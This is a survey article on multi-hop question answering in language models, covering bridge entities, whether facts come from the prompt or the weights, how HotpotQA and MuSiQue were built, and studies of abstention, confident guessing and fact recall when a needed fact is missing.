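# Missing Facts and Bridge Reasoning in Language-Model Question Answering

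## Two-hop questions and where their facts come from

Multi-hop question answering is the task of answering questions that require two or more facts linked by a shared item. Each factual step is called a hop. Researchers use the task to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns by predicting text, and the facts it picks up are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These facts make up its parametric knowledge. A model can also use facts in its prompt, the text that a user or a search program gives it. A fact that a question needs may therefore be in the prompt, in the weights, in both or in neither, and a wrong answer means something different in each case.

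*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) introduces its benchmark with the question "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" Answering it requires two facts, that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* and that he was born in 1946. The question does not name Spielberg. He is the bridge entity because he is the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write such a chain as two triples, (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3). For the *Jaws* question:

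- (e1, r1, e2) = (*Jaws*, director, Steven Spielberg)
- (e2, r2, e3) = (Steven Spielberg, birth year, 1946)

Here e1 is the first item, r1 the first relation, e2 the bridge entity, r2 the second relation and e3 the answer. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) uses the same triples but calls e1 the source entity and e3 the target entity. Each relation works like a function that takes one item and returns another, so the whole question is r2(r1(e1)). Each relation must therefore return one value, as "birth year" does but "film directed by" does not, since Spielberg made dozens. Yang and colleagues accept the only value or the best-known one, while Detkov and colleagues use only 30 single-valued relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They also discard a chain if Wikidata links e1 directly to e3, because a model could then reach the answer without the bridge.

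Replacing the description "the director of *Jaws*" with the name "Steven Spielberg" turns the two-hop question into a one-hop question with the same answer. Much of the experimental work on the subject relies on comparing how models answer the two questions.

### Prompt, weights, both or neither

Each of the two facts can be in any of four places, which gives sixteen combinations. Many differ very little, so the table includes only the ones that matter. In the table, "director fact" means (*Jaws*, director, Steven Spielberg) and "birth-year fact" means (Steven Spielberg, birth year, 1946).

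| Director fact | Birth-year fact | What happens with the *Jaws* question |
|---|---|---|
| weights | weights | The model must recall Spielberg, recall 1946 and join the two |
| prompt | prompt | The model must find both facts in the text and join them |
| prompt | weights | The text names Spielberg as director; the model must recall 1946 |
| weights | prompt | The model must recall Spielberg, then find his birth year in the text |
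| both | both | Text and memory agree, and the model can use either for each hop |
| **prompt** | **neither** | **The missing-fact case: the text names Spielberg as director, and no source gives his birth year** |
| weights | neither | The model can recall Spielberg but has no birth year for him |
| neither | prompt or weights | 1946 is available as Spielberg's birth year, but nothing ties him to *Jaws* |
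| neither | neither | The model can only guess |

The row in bold names the director, but a model that lacks his birth year still can't answer the question. This case is hypothetical for Spielberg, because his birth year appears many times in any large model's training data. It becomes real when the director is obscure.

Experimenters control where the facts are. Detkov and colleagues give every entity an invented name when they want the facts to be only in the prompt, so the model can't answer from memory. They also mix in sixteen decoy chains with the same relations, so the model can't simply pick out the only birth year in the prompt. To test facts in the weights, they first ask each hop as a separate question and keep a chain only if the model gets every hop right. For the "both" row, they state the facts in the prompt under their real names.

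*Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that can draw a fact from their original weights, the prompt, or an adapter, which is a small add-on to the weights that a second network generates from a text. The models did not reliably combine facts across all three sources, and the main failure involved the adapter. A fact added to the weights after the original training may therefore be less usable than one learned during it, even though both count as parametric.

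In closed-book answering, a model uses only what it learned in training. In open-context answering, the prompt also includes documents or facts. A gold context consists of exactly the passages that together contain every fact the question needs. For the *Jaws* question, these are one passage that names the director and one that gives Spielberg's birth year. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes gold documents as those that answer the single-hop questions inside the larger one. Experiments often mix the gold passages with distractors, which are passages on related matters that do not help answer the question.

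Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a looser definition in *Sufficient Context*. They call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is right, so a passage that wrongly gave Spielberg's birth year as 1950 would pass. But their test is strict about the links between facts. A text saying that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient for answering where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it adds that the mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

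A model can combine facts through a chain of thought or through latent reasoning. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before it answers, such as "Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*; his birth year is 1946". This includes the separate "thinking" text that many newer models produce before they reply. In latent reasoning, the model combines the facts inside the network without writing any intermediate steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) compares the two by asking the same question with instructions either to work step by step or to give only the answer.

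Two-hop reasoning within a step and chain of thought can be combined. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that could take two hops inside each written step would reason up to twice as deep as a one-hop model in a chain of thought of the same length. In terms of the table, a chain of thought moves the bridge from the weights to the written text. It doesn't directly help when the birth year is in neither.

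### Four causes of the same wrong answer

Suppose a model replies "1951" to the *Jaws* question. There are four possible explanations.

- The model never learned one of the facts, so that its weights hold, say, no birth year for Spielberg.
- The model learned the fact but cannot recall it from this question, although it might complete a sentence in Spielberg's biography correctly.
- The model can recall both facts when asked for each alone, but does not join them.
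- The model is working from supplied documents, and the documents lack a fact that it needed from them.

A final score is the share of questions answered correctly, so it doesn't distinguish among the four failures. For example, two models could each answer 50 of 100 two-hop questions correctly. The first might recall both facts for only 50 questions but join them every time, while the second recalls both facts for all 100 but joins them only half the time. Teaching more facts would help the first model but not the second.

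Asking each hop separately helps tell these two models apart. A standard measure is the compositionality gap, which is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those whose separate hops it answers correctly. But a model can miss a single hop for different reasons. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that cannot say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. The model's weights may contain nothing about the gig, or the model may be able to say where Oasis first played and fail only when the question is reversed. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases. Calderon and colleagues recommend more training data or a larger model if the fact is absent, and later-stage training that improves access if the fact is present but the model cannot retrieve it.

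When a model answers from supplied documents, a wrong answer may mean that the documents lacked the needed fact or that the model failed to use it. Joren and colleagues devised the notion of sufficient context to separate these two cases. Correct answers are just as hard to interpret. When Huang and colleagues removed the passage that supported the first hop, accuracy fell, but models still answered a fair number of questions correctly. Accuracy alone does not show whether they recalled the missing fact from memory, guessed, or found a shortcut to the answer that bypasses the bridge.

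### How HotpotQA and MuSiQue were built

Two datasets, both made from Wikipedia, supply many of the questions in this field. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built one of them, *HotpotQA*, using hyperlinks between articles. If the opening paragraph of one article links to a second article, the subject of the second can usually serve as a bridge. In their example, "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", the bridge is Thom Yorke. They showed pairs of linked paragraphs to paid crowd workers, who wrote questions that needed both paragraphs and marked the sentences that supported the answer.

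HotpotQA contains 112,779 questions. About a quarter compare two items from the same category, such as two basketball players. In a hand-checked sample of 100 questions from the harder portion set aside for testing, 42% were chains in which a reader has to identify the bridge before the next hop makes sense, so a HotpotQA score only partly measures performance on two-hop questions like the *Jaws* one. In the usual setting, the model sees the two gold paragraphs shuffled among eight distractors.

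*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a weakness of HotpotQA with a question that asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A system is meant to identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut first. But the supplied paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a system can return that novel without finding out who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

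Trivedi and colleagues use probability to describe the danger of models skipping hops. If a model gets each hop right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets through k hops with probability at most p^k. For p = 0.9, that is 81% at two hops and about 66% at four. A model that skips to the last hop succeeds at some rate r, which does not fall as the chain grows. A good dataset keeps r well below p and also below p^k, so that a model does better by taking every hop.

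MuSiQue therefore builds its questions from the bottom up, by joining single-hop questions from five existing datasets. In each pair, the answer to one question is a named entity that the other mentions. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

Two filters came next. One removed opening questions that a trained model could answer without the passage. The other deleted the bridge's name from the follow-up question and dropped the question if a model could still find the answer among ten paragraphs; only 26.5% of follow-up questions passed. Crowd workers then wrote the composed questions, producing about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, each with 20 paragraphs. Each question also has an unanswerable version, in which no paragraph contains the answer to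 one of the hops. When that hop is the second of two, the prompt contains the bridge but not the fact that follows it. This is the missing-fact case if the model's weights also lack that fact.

MuSiQue's filter for questions that a model could answer from memory is now dated. It relied on Longformer, a 2020 language model that is tiny by current standards, and Trivedi and colleagues applied it only to the first question of each pair. Nobody checked whether a model could answer the second question from memory, such as who succeeded Sam Nujoma. Later models were trained on far more text, very probably including Wikipedia, and they retain more of it. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that closed-book accuracy on SQuAD and Natural Questions, two of MuSiQue's five sources, rose with model size as larger models memorized more of their training data.

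The effect on the composed questions is large. *Hi-Q* (2026) reports closed-book results as F1, a score from 0 to 100 for the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 21.7 on MuSiQue and 39.7 on HotpotQA. GPT-5 (2025) scored 37.6 on MuSiQue, and *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) cites a score above 26 for the open model Llama-3.3-70B. A higher score on HotpotQA is expected because its filters are weaker, but its yes/no questions, which a model can guess, probably help too.

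Closed-book scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a question-answering system could still recover most of its correct HotpotQA answers without any retrieved text when the prompt pushed the model to guess. Without that push, it gave no correct answers. A closed-book score of zero can therefore occur even when the model could answer some questions correctly.

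As a result, a test meant for the "prompt, prompt" row of the table ends up in the "both, both" row even though its questions haven't changed. When GPT-5 broke MuSiQue questions into parts for the *Hi-Q* experiments, it often filled in bridge entities that the search had not returned. *Hi-Q* kept GPT-4o-mini as the reader in its main comparisons, partly because the search's contribution is easier to see with a model that has memorized less.

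## What models do when the bridge is given but the next fact is missing

If a question asks when the director of *Jaws* was born, a prompt that names Steven Spielberg as the director completes the first hop but makes the second, finding his birth year, no easier. How much the prompt helps depends on whether the model can get his birth year from any source.

Let b be the chance that a model finds the bridge without help, q the chance that the next fact is available to it, c the chance that it uses an available fact correctly, and g the chance that a guess is right. A fact counts as unavailable whether the model never learned it or merely cannot recall it. When the prompt supplies the bridge, the model has the next fact with probability q and guesses otherwise, so its accuracy is

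qc + (1 − q)g

When the prompt does not supply the bridge, the model must both find it and have the next fact, which happens with probability bq. In all other cases it guesses, and its accuracy is

bqc + (1 − bq)g

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the gain from supplying the bridge:

(1 − b) × q × (c − g)

The gain from the hint is a product, so it is zero when any of its factors is zero. The factor 1 − b is zero if the model would have found the bridge anyway. If the next fact is never available, q is zero, so even a model that cannot identify any film director gains nothing from the hint.

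For example, the values b = 0.8, q = 0.3, c = 0.95 and g = 0.05 describe a model that usually works out who directed a film but seldom knows when the director was born.

| What the prompt supplies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.266 |
| The bridge | 0.320 |
| The next fact, without the bridge | 0.770 |
| Both | 0.950 |

Naming the bridge, Spielberg, adds 5.4 points on its own, while giving the birth year adds 50.4. Once the birth year is in the prompt, naming Spielberg adds another 18 points, because the prompt then contains a fact the model can look up under his name.

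These numbers are an illustration. The formula treats the steps as independent, but missing facts tend to cluster. For example, a model that lacks the director of an obscure film often lacks the director's birth year too. Supplying the bridge helps only on questions where the model lacks the bridge but has the next fact. Clustering makes such questions rarer than (1 − b)q suggests, so the formula probably overstates how much the hint helps. It also uses one guess rate for every kind of gap and assumes that the model always answers, and experiments contradict both assumptions.

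### Adding confirmed facts one at a time

Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, studied how sure a model sounds as facts are added to its prompt. In the main test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 160 three-hop questions from MuSiQue, using five passages that a search program fetched for each question. Lathkar then repeated the run with the correct answer to the first sub-question added to the prompt, then with two sub-answers, then with all three. The last sub-answer of a MuSiQue question is the final answer, so the prompt in the last run already contained it.

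To measure confident error, Lathkar used a script that scored each answer's confidence from its wording, lowering the score for hedging phrases and raising it for specific names. Lathkar also ran every question through a second system, which looks facts up in a graph of entities extracted from the documents. This system did better than the ordinary search on 99 questions and did not on the other 61. The reported figure is an AUC, here the chance that a random question from the 99 drew a more confident answer than a random question from the 61. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence is unrelated to the group a question belongs to. Above 0.5, the model tends to sound more confident on the questions where a better search would have helped it.

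The table gives this figure for the main test and several variants. Bold marks values significantly above 0.5.

| Test | No facts | One fact | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, with passages | **0.613** | **0.656** | **0.595** | 0.536 |
| Sonnet 4.6, no passages | **0.594** | 0.534 | 0.522 | 0.541 |
| Sonnet 4.6, with passages, second confidence measure | **0.616** | **0.589** | 0.492 | 0.551 |
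| Claude Haiku 4.5, with passages | 0.570 | 0.526 | **0.626** | 0.533 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with passages | **0.616** | **0.591** | **0.598** | **0.583** |
| Sonnet 4.6, 264 two-hop questions, with passages | **0.682** | **0.676** | **0.587** | n/a |

In the main test, the figure peaks at 0.656 after one fact. Lathkar explains that a single confirmed step anchors the model, which then fills in the remaining hops from memory more confidently than before. When Lathkar removed the passages, the same fact lowered the figure from 0.594 to 0.534. On this account, the passages matter because they supply plausible-looking material for the hops the model invents.

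The evidence for the rise is weak, because each significance test compares one value with 0.5 and none compares 0.656 with 0.613. By the usual approximation, an AUC near 0.6 from groups of 99 and 61 has a standard error of about 0.045, slightly more than the rise of 0.043. Comparing the same questions before and after is somewhat more sensitive than this suggests, but the peak could still be noise. Sonnet shows no peak under the second confidence measure, which Lathkar computed from the same saved answers, and Llama shows no peak at all. Haiku peaks after two facts by one measure and after one fact by the other. Lathkar proposes a law that in a chain of n hops the peak comes after n/3 facts, rounded down. However, only the three-hop chains show a rise, while the value for four-hop chains falls slightly from 0.672 to 0.649. Nobody has tested the law's prediction for six-hop chains.

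Lathkar sorted the questions into the 99 and the 61 once, before adding any facts, so the groups record which questions were hard for the original system. An answer that a new fact has corrected still counts with the 99. The AUC is therefore not a rate of confident wrong answers, although Lathkar describes it as one. After three facts, the prompt contained the final answer, so the model no longer had to reason. The drop to chance at that point therefore doesn't prove, as Lathkar claims, that missing knowledge rather than weak reasoning caused the misplaced confidence.

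For a two-hop question like the *Jaws* one, the last row matters most, because the one confirmed fact is the bridge. Naming the bridge barely changed the misplaced confidence, which went from 0.682 to 0.676. It stayed well above 0.5, so a confident tone is a poor sign that the model has the second fact.

Larger models may be worse in this respect. On three-hop questions, with the fuller confidence measure from Lathkar's system, the figure was 0.582 for Haiku 4.5, 0.702 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.731 for Opus 4.6, the largest of the three. Lathkar suggests that a model that has memorized more facts can build a more convincing wrong chain. The pattern does not clearly hold for other companies' models, since OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 0.527.

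### Pages that come close to the fact

A supplied document can also come close to the missing fact without containing it. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, tested this with questions about which disease a drug treats or must not be used for. The question names the drug, so the model is in the position of someone who already knows the director is Spielberg and needs one more fact about him. They sorted pages about the drugs into three kinds:

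- A *named* page contains the exact disease.
- A *family-only* page contains a broader category, such as hyperlipidemia where the answer is familial hyperlipidemia.
- A *silent* page is about the drug and contains neither.

A silent page about Spielberg would be a biography that omits his date of birth, while a family-only page would give only the decade of his birth, the 1940s. Joren and colleagues would label both as insufficient context.

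Each question offered five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". Rayeed and colleagues chose the wrong diseases from those most closely related to the answer in a standard catalogue, so a category name could not rule them all out. The table covers the 481 questions where all four wrong diseases were closely related in this way. In each cell, the left number is the percentage of questions on which the model abstained, and the right number is precision, the percentage of its remaining answers that were correct.

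| Model | Named page | Family-only page | Silent page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 / 95.0 | 55.3 / 59.4 | 83.8 / 84.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.5 / 83.7 | 18.1 / 45.5 | 45.0 / 55.7 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 19.8 / 90.6 | 43.3 / 53.3 | 75.0 / 60.0 |

Averaged over the three models, a page that lacked the fact entirely raised abstention by 28.5 points compared with asking the same question closed-book, while a family-only page raised it by only 14.7. The gap of 13.8 points has a 95% interval of 7.5 to 20.3. It consists of 7.7 points of extra wrong answers and 6.1 points of extra right ones with the family-only page, and only the increase in wrong answers is statistically reliable. The gap was 22.1 points for OLMo 2, 18.2 for Granite and a negligible 1.1 for Qwen2.5 7B, which already abstained less on the family-only questions when it had no page.

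The three groups of pages concern different facts, so Rayeed and colleagues also edited pages to hold the fact fixed. They took 130 questions with named pages and made two versions of each page, one that replaced the disease with its category and one that deleted every sentence mentioning the disease. Models abstained 17.4 percentage points less often on the version with the category. This is better evidence than the comparison between groups that the near miss itself causes the guessing. A similar edit to pages about which species eat, infest or pollinate which others lowered abstention by 27.7 points. In that test, precision on family-only pages was 22% to 28%, compared with 20% for picking a species at random.

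In the formula, a category raises g. If a page puts Spielberg's birth in the 1940s, a random guess at the year has one chance in ten of being right. The models behaved as if their odds were much better. On family-only pages, the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters assigned their wrong guesses an average probability of 0.77 to 0.99. The page on the antibiotic moxifloxacin mentioned only pneumonia, and all five models in the study named a specific bacterial pneumonia instead of abstaining.

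Part of this comes from the multiple-choice format. When Rayeed and colleagues asked 120 questions with no options, no model produced the exact disease from a page that gave only its family, but 17.5% to 45.0% of the answers gave the category. "Sometime in the 1940s" is a true but incomplete answer to the *Jaws* question, and a scoring scheme that accepts only the year would mark it wrong.

### When the bridge is missing and the answer is there

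Experimenters have also removed the bridge and left the answer in the prompt, which tests the assumption of a single guess rate. Huang and colleagues deleted the passage that supported the first hop of MuSiQue questions. They also asked each first-hop question alone, without documents, and split the results by whether the model knew the answer. With chain of thought, Qwen2.5 7B had answered about 40% of two-hop questions correctly in both groups. After the deletion, it answered 30.0% correctly when it knew the first hop and 14.8% when it did not and so had no source for the bridge. Memory made up for much of the missing passage when the model knew the first hop.

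Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, raised that share. After the same model was fine-tuned on MuSiQue, the deletion lowered its accuracy from 63.9% to 36.2% on two-hop questions whose first-hop fact it did not know. It could have skipped the bridge only on the questions it still got right, by picking the likeliest answer from the remaining passage. Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned it only on questions that have answers, so that training had not taught it to stop when a link was missing. The deletion had little effect on longer chains. Where the fine-tuned model did not know the first-hop fact, its accuracy went from 57.7% to 54.4% on three-hop questions and from 56.2% to 57.2% on four-hop ones.

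Some of those answers may have come from memory of the whole chain. Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) largely prevented this in *NEOQA* by having GPT-4o invent people, companies and timelines of news events, then write articles and questions about them. In one example, a blogger named Selvia Renek publishes an investigative piece that spreads under a hashtag. A later article reports that Renek doubted whether a certification program would be robust enough. The question asks what the writer of the piece with that hashtag doubted about the program, and Renek is the bridge. Each question had seven options, including that the evidence was insufficient to answer it.

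Glockner and colleagues then left out the articles that contained one or both of the two facts. They tested seven open models of up to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Phi3 families. With complete evidence, the models answered 67.5% to 82.9% of the multi-hop questions correctly. When evidence was missing, the correct response was to abstain, and the models did so on only 3.1% to 44.9% of the questions. GPT-4 Turbo, tested on a smaller sample, scored 88% with complete evidence and 25.3% with incomplete evidence.

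When models failed to abstain, their errors depended on which fact was missing. When the bridge was present but the answer was missing, as in the *Jaws* case, 52.9% to 77.9% of the errors were wrong options. When the answer was present but the bridge was missing, 69.7% to 90.7% of the errors were the original correct answer. Abstaining was easiest for models when both facts were missing and hardest when only the bridge was. In the Renek example, the later article describes one person with one doubt about the program, so a reader who has only that article can pick the right option even though nothing connects the person to the hashtag.

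So g is high when the text contains the answer but not the bridge, and much lower when it contains the bridge but not the answer. When the answer is already in the prompt, supplying the bridge therefore gains even less than the formula predicts, because a model would often have found the answer without it. Even without any documents, g can be high. GPT-4 Turbo, choosing among four options with no articles, answered 53.6% of a sample of the multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 25% by chance. Glockner and colleagues found no giveaways in the wording and suspect that a model can easily predict text from a similar model.

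Irrelevant text in the prompt makes a missing fact harder to spot. With only the relevant articles in the prompt, Qwen2.5 14B mostly abstained when one fact was missing. With 80 irrelevant articles added, it answered the questions that lacked a bridge as if the evidence were complete. Chain of thought did not consistently help. For the smallest Phi3 model, it raised correct abstention on multi-hop questions from 3.1% to 42.7% but lowered accuracy on answerable ones from 79.8% to 53.8%. The largest Qwen2.5 model abstained slightly less with chain of thought than without it. On Omanic, another benchmark of multi-hop questions, chain of thought also stops helping as facts go missing.

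### Whether models can tell that a fact is missing

A model that guesses may have failed to notice that a fact is missing, or may have noticed and guessed anyway. *IterCOMP* (Yun and Kim, 2026) tested separately whether models notice. It took 400 MuSiQue questions at each length from two to four hops and replaced the documents with a short list of sub-questions and their answers. The list either covered every hop or stopped partway, and the models only had to judge whether it contained enough evidence.

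In the two-hop questions with partial evidence, the list contained the bridge but not the fact after it. GPT-4o correctly judged the evidence insufficient on 95.5% of these questions, GPT-3.5 on 88.3%, Mistral-7B on 71.8% and Llama-3.1-8B on 71.3%. Yun and Kim then tested whether each model could identify the missing fact by having it write a follow-up question, such as "When was Steven Spielberg born?" At two hops, GPT-4o's follow-ups matched the topic of the missing sub-question 97.9% of the time, though GPT-4o also judged the matches. Llama-3.1-8B's follow-ups matched 81.3% of the time.

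Some of this success comes from models' tendency to call evidence insufficient even when it is complete. Across all lengths, GPT-4o recognized partial evidence 97.8% of the time but accepted complete evidence only 74.0% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B accepted complete evidence on only 47.3% of the four-hop questions. Mistral-7B scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on F1, which counts both kinds of mistake (84.3 versus 83.6).

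These models did far better than those Glockner and colleagues tested, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Yun and Kim supplied a few clean facts and asked directly whether they were sufficient, whereas Glockner and colleagues supplied up to 120 news articles and asked the models to answer the question, with abstaining as one of seven options. The comparison still suggests that much of the guessing happens in models that could detect the missing fact if a prompt asked them to look for it.

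### Why models guess, and the price of abstaining

Most benchmarks encourage guessing because they award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess has an expected score of g, the probability that it is right, which is above zero, while abstaining scores zero. In the worked example with the bridge supplied, guessing on every missing fact raises accuracy from 0.285 to 0.320. It also produces wrong answers on 66.5% of all questions, but these score the same as abstentions.

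In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of scoring keeps models guessing, because developers tune their models to do well on the benchmarks everyone reports. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and a guess with a 5% chance of success has an expected value of −2.8.

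Glockner and colleagues' score works on a similar principle. It is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions, so low accuracy on either lowers the score. The smallest Phi3 model answered 79.8% of the answerable multi-hop questions and abstained on almost none of the unanswerable ones. Its score over the whole benchmark was 12.9, below the 14.3 that random choice would produce.

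Training data also encourage models to answer when a fact is missing. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) observes that a typical training example contains a question, a context that includes the answer, and the answer, but doesn't indicate whether a smaller context would have been enough. The paper proposes building a series of contexts for each question, ordered by how much evidence they contain. The model learns to abstain until it reaches the first sufficient context, then to answer, and to keep the same answer when further evidence repeats what it already has. If a question depends on two facts and the context contains only one, the model should usually abstain.

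Adding a sentence to the prompt can achieve much of this without training. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote three-part questions and supplied reference material that covered only some of the parts. One question asked whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score an applicant needs and whether a 70% average is enough. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 30 cases five times, with the cases made up of five scenarios and six versions of the material for each. Without special instructions, Haiku made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama on 90%. When Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say where it did not cover a part, the rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama.

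With the instruction, Haiku still answered every part of a question that the material covered, while Llama withheld 7% of those parts. Both models still sometimes overstated the source, for instance turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". A stricter judge model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found an unsupported addition in 17% of Haiku's covered parts and 19% of Llama's. The study is a pilot by one researcher who also wrote the material and the hand labels, but a fall from 71% or 90% to nearly nothing is too large for those limitations to explain. A bigger limitation for this topic is that no part of a question depends on the answer to another, whereas finding the birth year of the director of *Jaws* requires first knowing that Spielberg directed it. Mohammadi names questions that combine two pieces of the material as a next step.

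Rayeed and colleagues saw much less benefit when they told models to choose "Not enough information to tell" if a page gave only a broad disease category. Abstention rose by 15.2 points on those pages, but it also rose by 9.1 points on pages that contained the exact answer, where the models lost 6.3 points of correct answers. Of the answers the models still gave on category-only pages, between 47.9% and 64.9% were correct. The models became more cautious on both kinds of page without getting better at telling a category from a specific disease. Misleading partial information does not by itself explain why the instruction did less here, because Mohammadi also tried to make the partial material suggest conclusions it did not support. The two studies used different models, and Rayeed and colleagues' models chose from a list of options, whereas Mohammadi's wrote their own answers.

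An overall score can hide or exaggerate this loss of correct answers, depending on how many of the questions have answers. Suppose an instruction stops all wrong guesses on missing facts but also makes a model withhold 7% of the answers it could have given. With q = 0.3 and the bridge supplied, accuracy falls from 0.320 to about 0.265, and wrong answers fall from 68% of all questions to under 2%. With q = 0.95, the same instruction removes few errors, because few facts are missing, and lowers accuracy by more than six points. Whether to require abstention therefore depends on how often the documents will lack a needed fact, which a system's operator seldom knows in advance.

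How often a model abstains can also depend on earlier messages in the conversation. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) varied a hint in those messages and kept the evidence the same. With partial evidence, a confident earlier message from the assistant made Gemma abstain 14.3 points less often. A user who insisted on a claim raised abstention by 38.0 points for gpt-oss and 15.4 points for Qwen3.5. Some of that increase may be an artefact, because the user asked the model to confirm the claim, and a reply that it could not do so counted as abstaining. Nemotron almost never abstained under any hint.

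## Facts a model never learned and facts it cannot recall

The formula for the value of a hint treats facts a model never learned and facts it cannot recall as equally unavailable. A single wrong answer is not enough to tell the two apart.

A very small hint can correct many wrong answers, which suggests that the model had not simply failed to learn those facts. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered wrongly and supplied only the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the right answer. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on questions whose answer was longer than one token. A random first token lowered accuracy. But the right first token also narrows the possible answers, as "Steven" does for film directors, and Sok and colleagues accept that a correction doesn't prove that the weights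 held the fact.

### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues built their test from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. To find out whether a model encodes this fact, they show it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name. The model must either continue the text or answer a question about it. Wikipedia is very probably in every large model's training data, so the excerpt recreates the context in which the fact appeared during training. They switch thinking off because the model might otherwise work out the name from other facts.

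The model responds to each question eight times, and a second model grades the responses. If c are correct and i are incorrect, the question's grade is

g = c / (c + i)

The model encodes the fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks.

The test for knowing a fact is stricter. The model gets four questions without the article. Two are differently worded versions of "Who was the bassist that formed the band?", and two run in reverse, from Paterson to the band. The model knows the fact only if g is above 0.5 on all four. Calderon and colleagues ask these questions with thinking off and again with thinking on, and sort each fact into one of five profiles:

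- Direct recall: the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: the model encodes the fact but knows it only after thinking.
- Recall failure: the model encodes the fact but does not know it even after thinking.
- Encoding failure: the model neither encodes the fact nor knows it.
- Inference without encoding: the model fails the encoding test but gets the answer by thinking, perhaps from related facts or by a good guess.

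They ran 13 models from Google's Gemini 3, Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 families and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 families. The table gives percentages of facts for six of these models. It omits inference without encoding, which never exceeded 1% for any of the six.

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
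| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

In summary, Calderon and colleagues report that frontier models encode 95% to 98% of facts. This fits GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, but the newer GPT-5.2 falls below that range. Even so, recall failures make up over 70% of the errors GPT-5.2 still makes after thinking. In the Gemma family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The larger model encoded far more facts but could not recall many of the additional ones.

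A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds in one of two tries, but it counts as unknown if the model fails even one of four. This inflates the number of recall failures for two-hop questions, because each hop runs in only one direction. The *Jaws* question, for example, never requires a model to go from 1946 back to Spielberg. For 40% to 50% of the facts counted as unknown, the larger models failed only the reversed questions.

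### Rare facts and reversed questions

A hop is reversed if it runs against the order in which the model's training text usually presented the fact. If a model learned about *Jaws* mostly from articles on Spielberg, the step from film to director is reversed. Twelve of the 13 models recalled fewer facts in reverse. GPT-5 gave the answer directly for 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and for 74% in reverse. When the models chose from four options, the disadvantage disappeared, and nine models did better on the reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the link in both directions and struggle only to recall it in reverse.

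A multiple-choice test is weak support for that conclusion, since a model can pick the option that best fits the question without having stored the fact. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this on a related task, naming a word from its definition. They replaced the right word among the four options with a wrong one that roughly fitted. Models chose the substitute 27.6% to 41.2% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When the right word was an option, models chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the substitute. Fit alone therefore helps somewhat, and it may help more than this test shows, because a correct answer fits better than any substitute.

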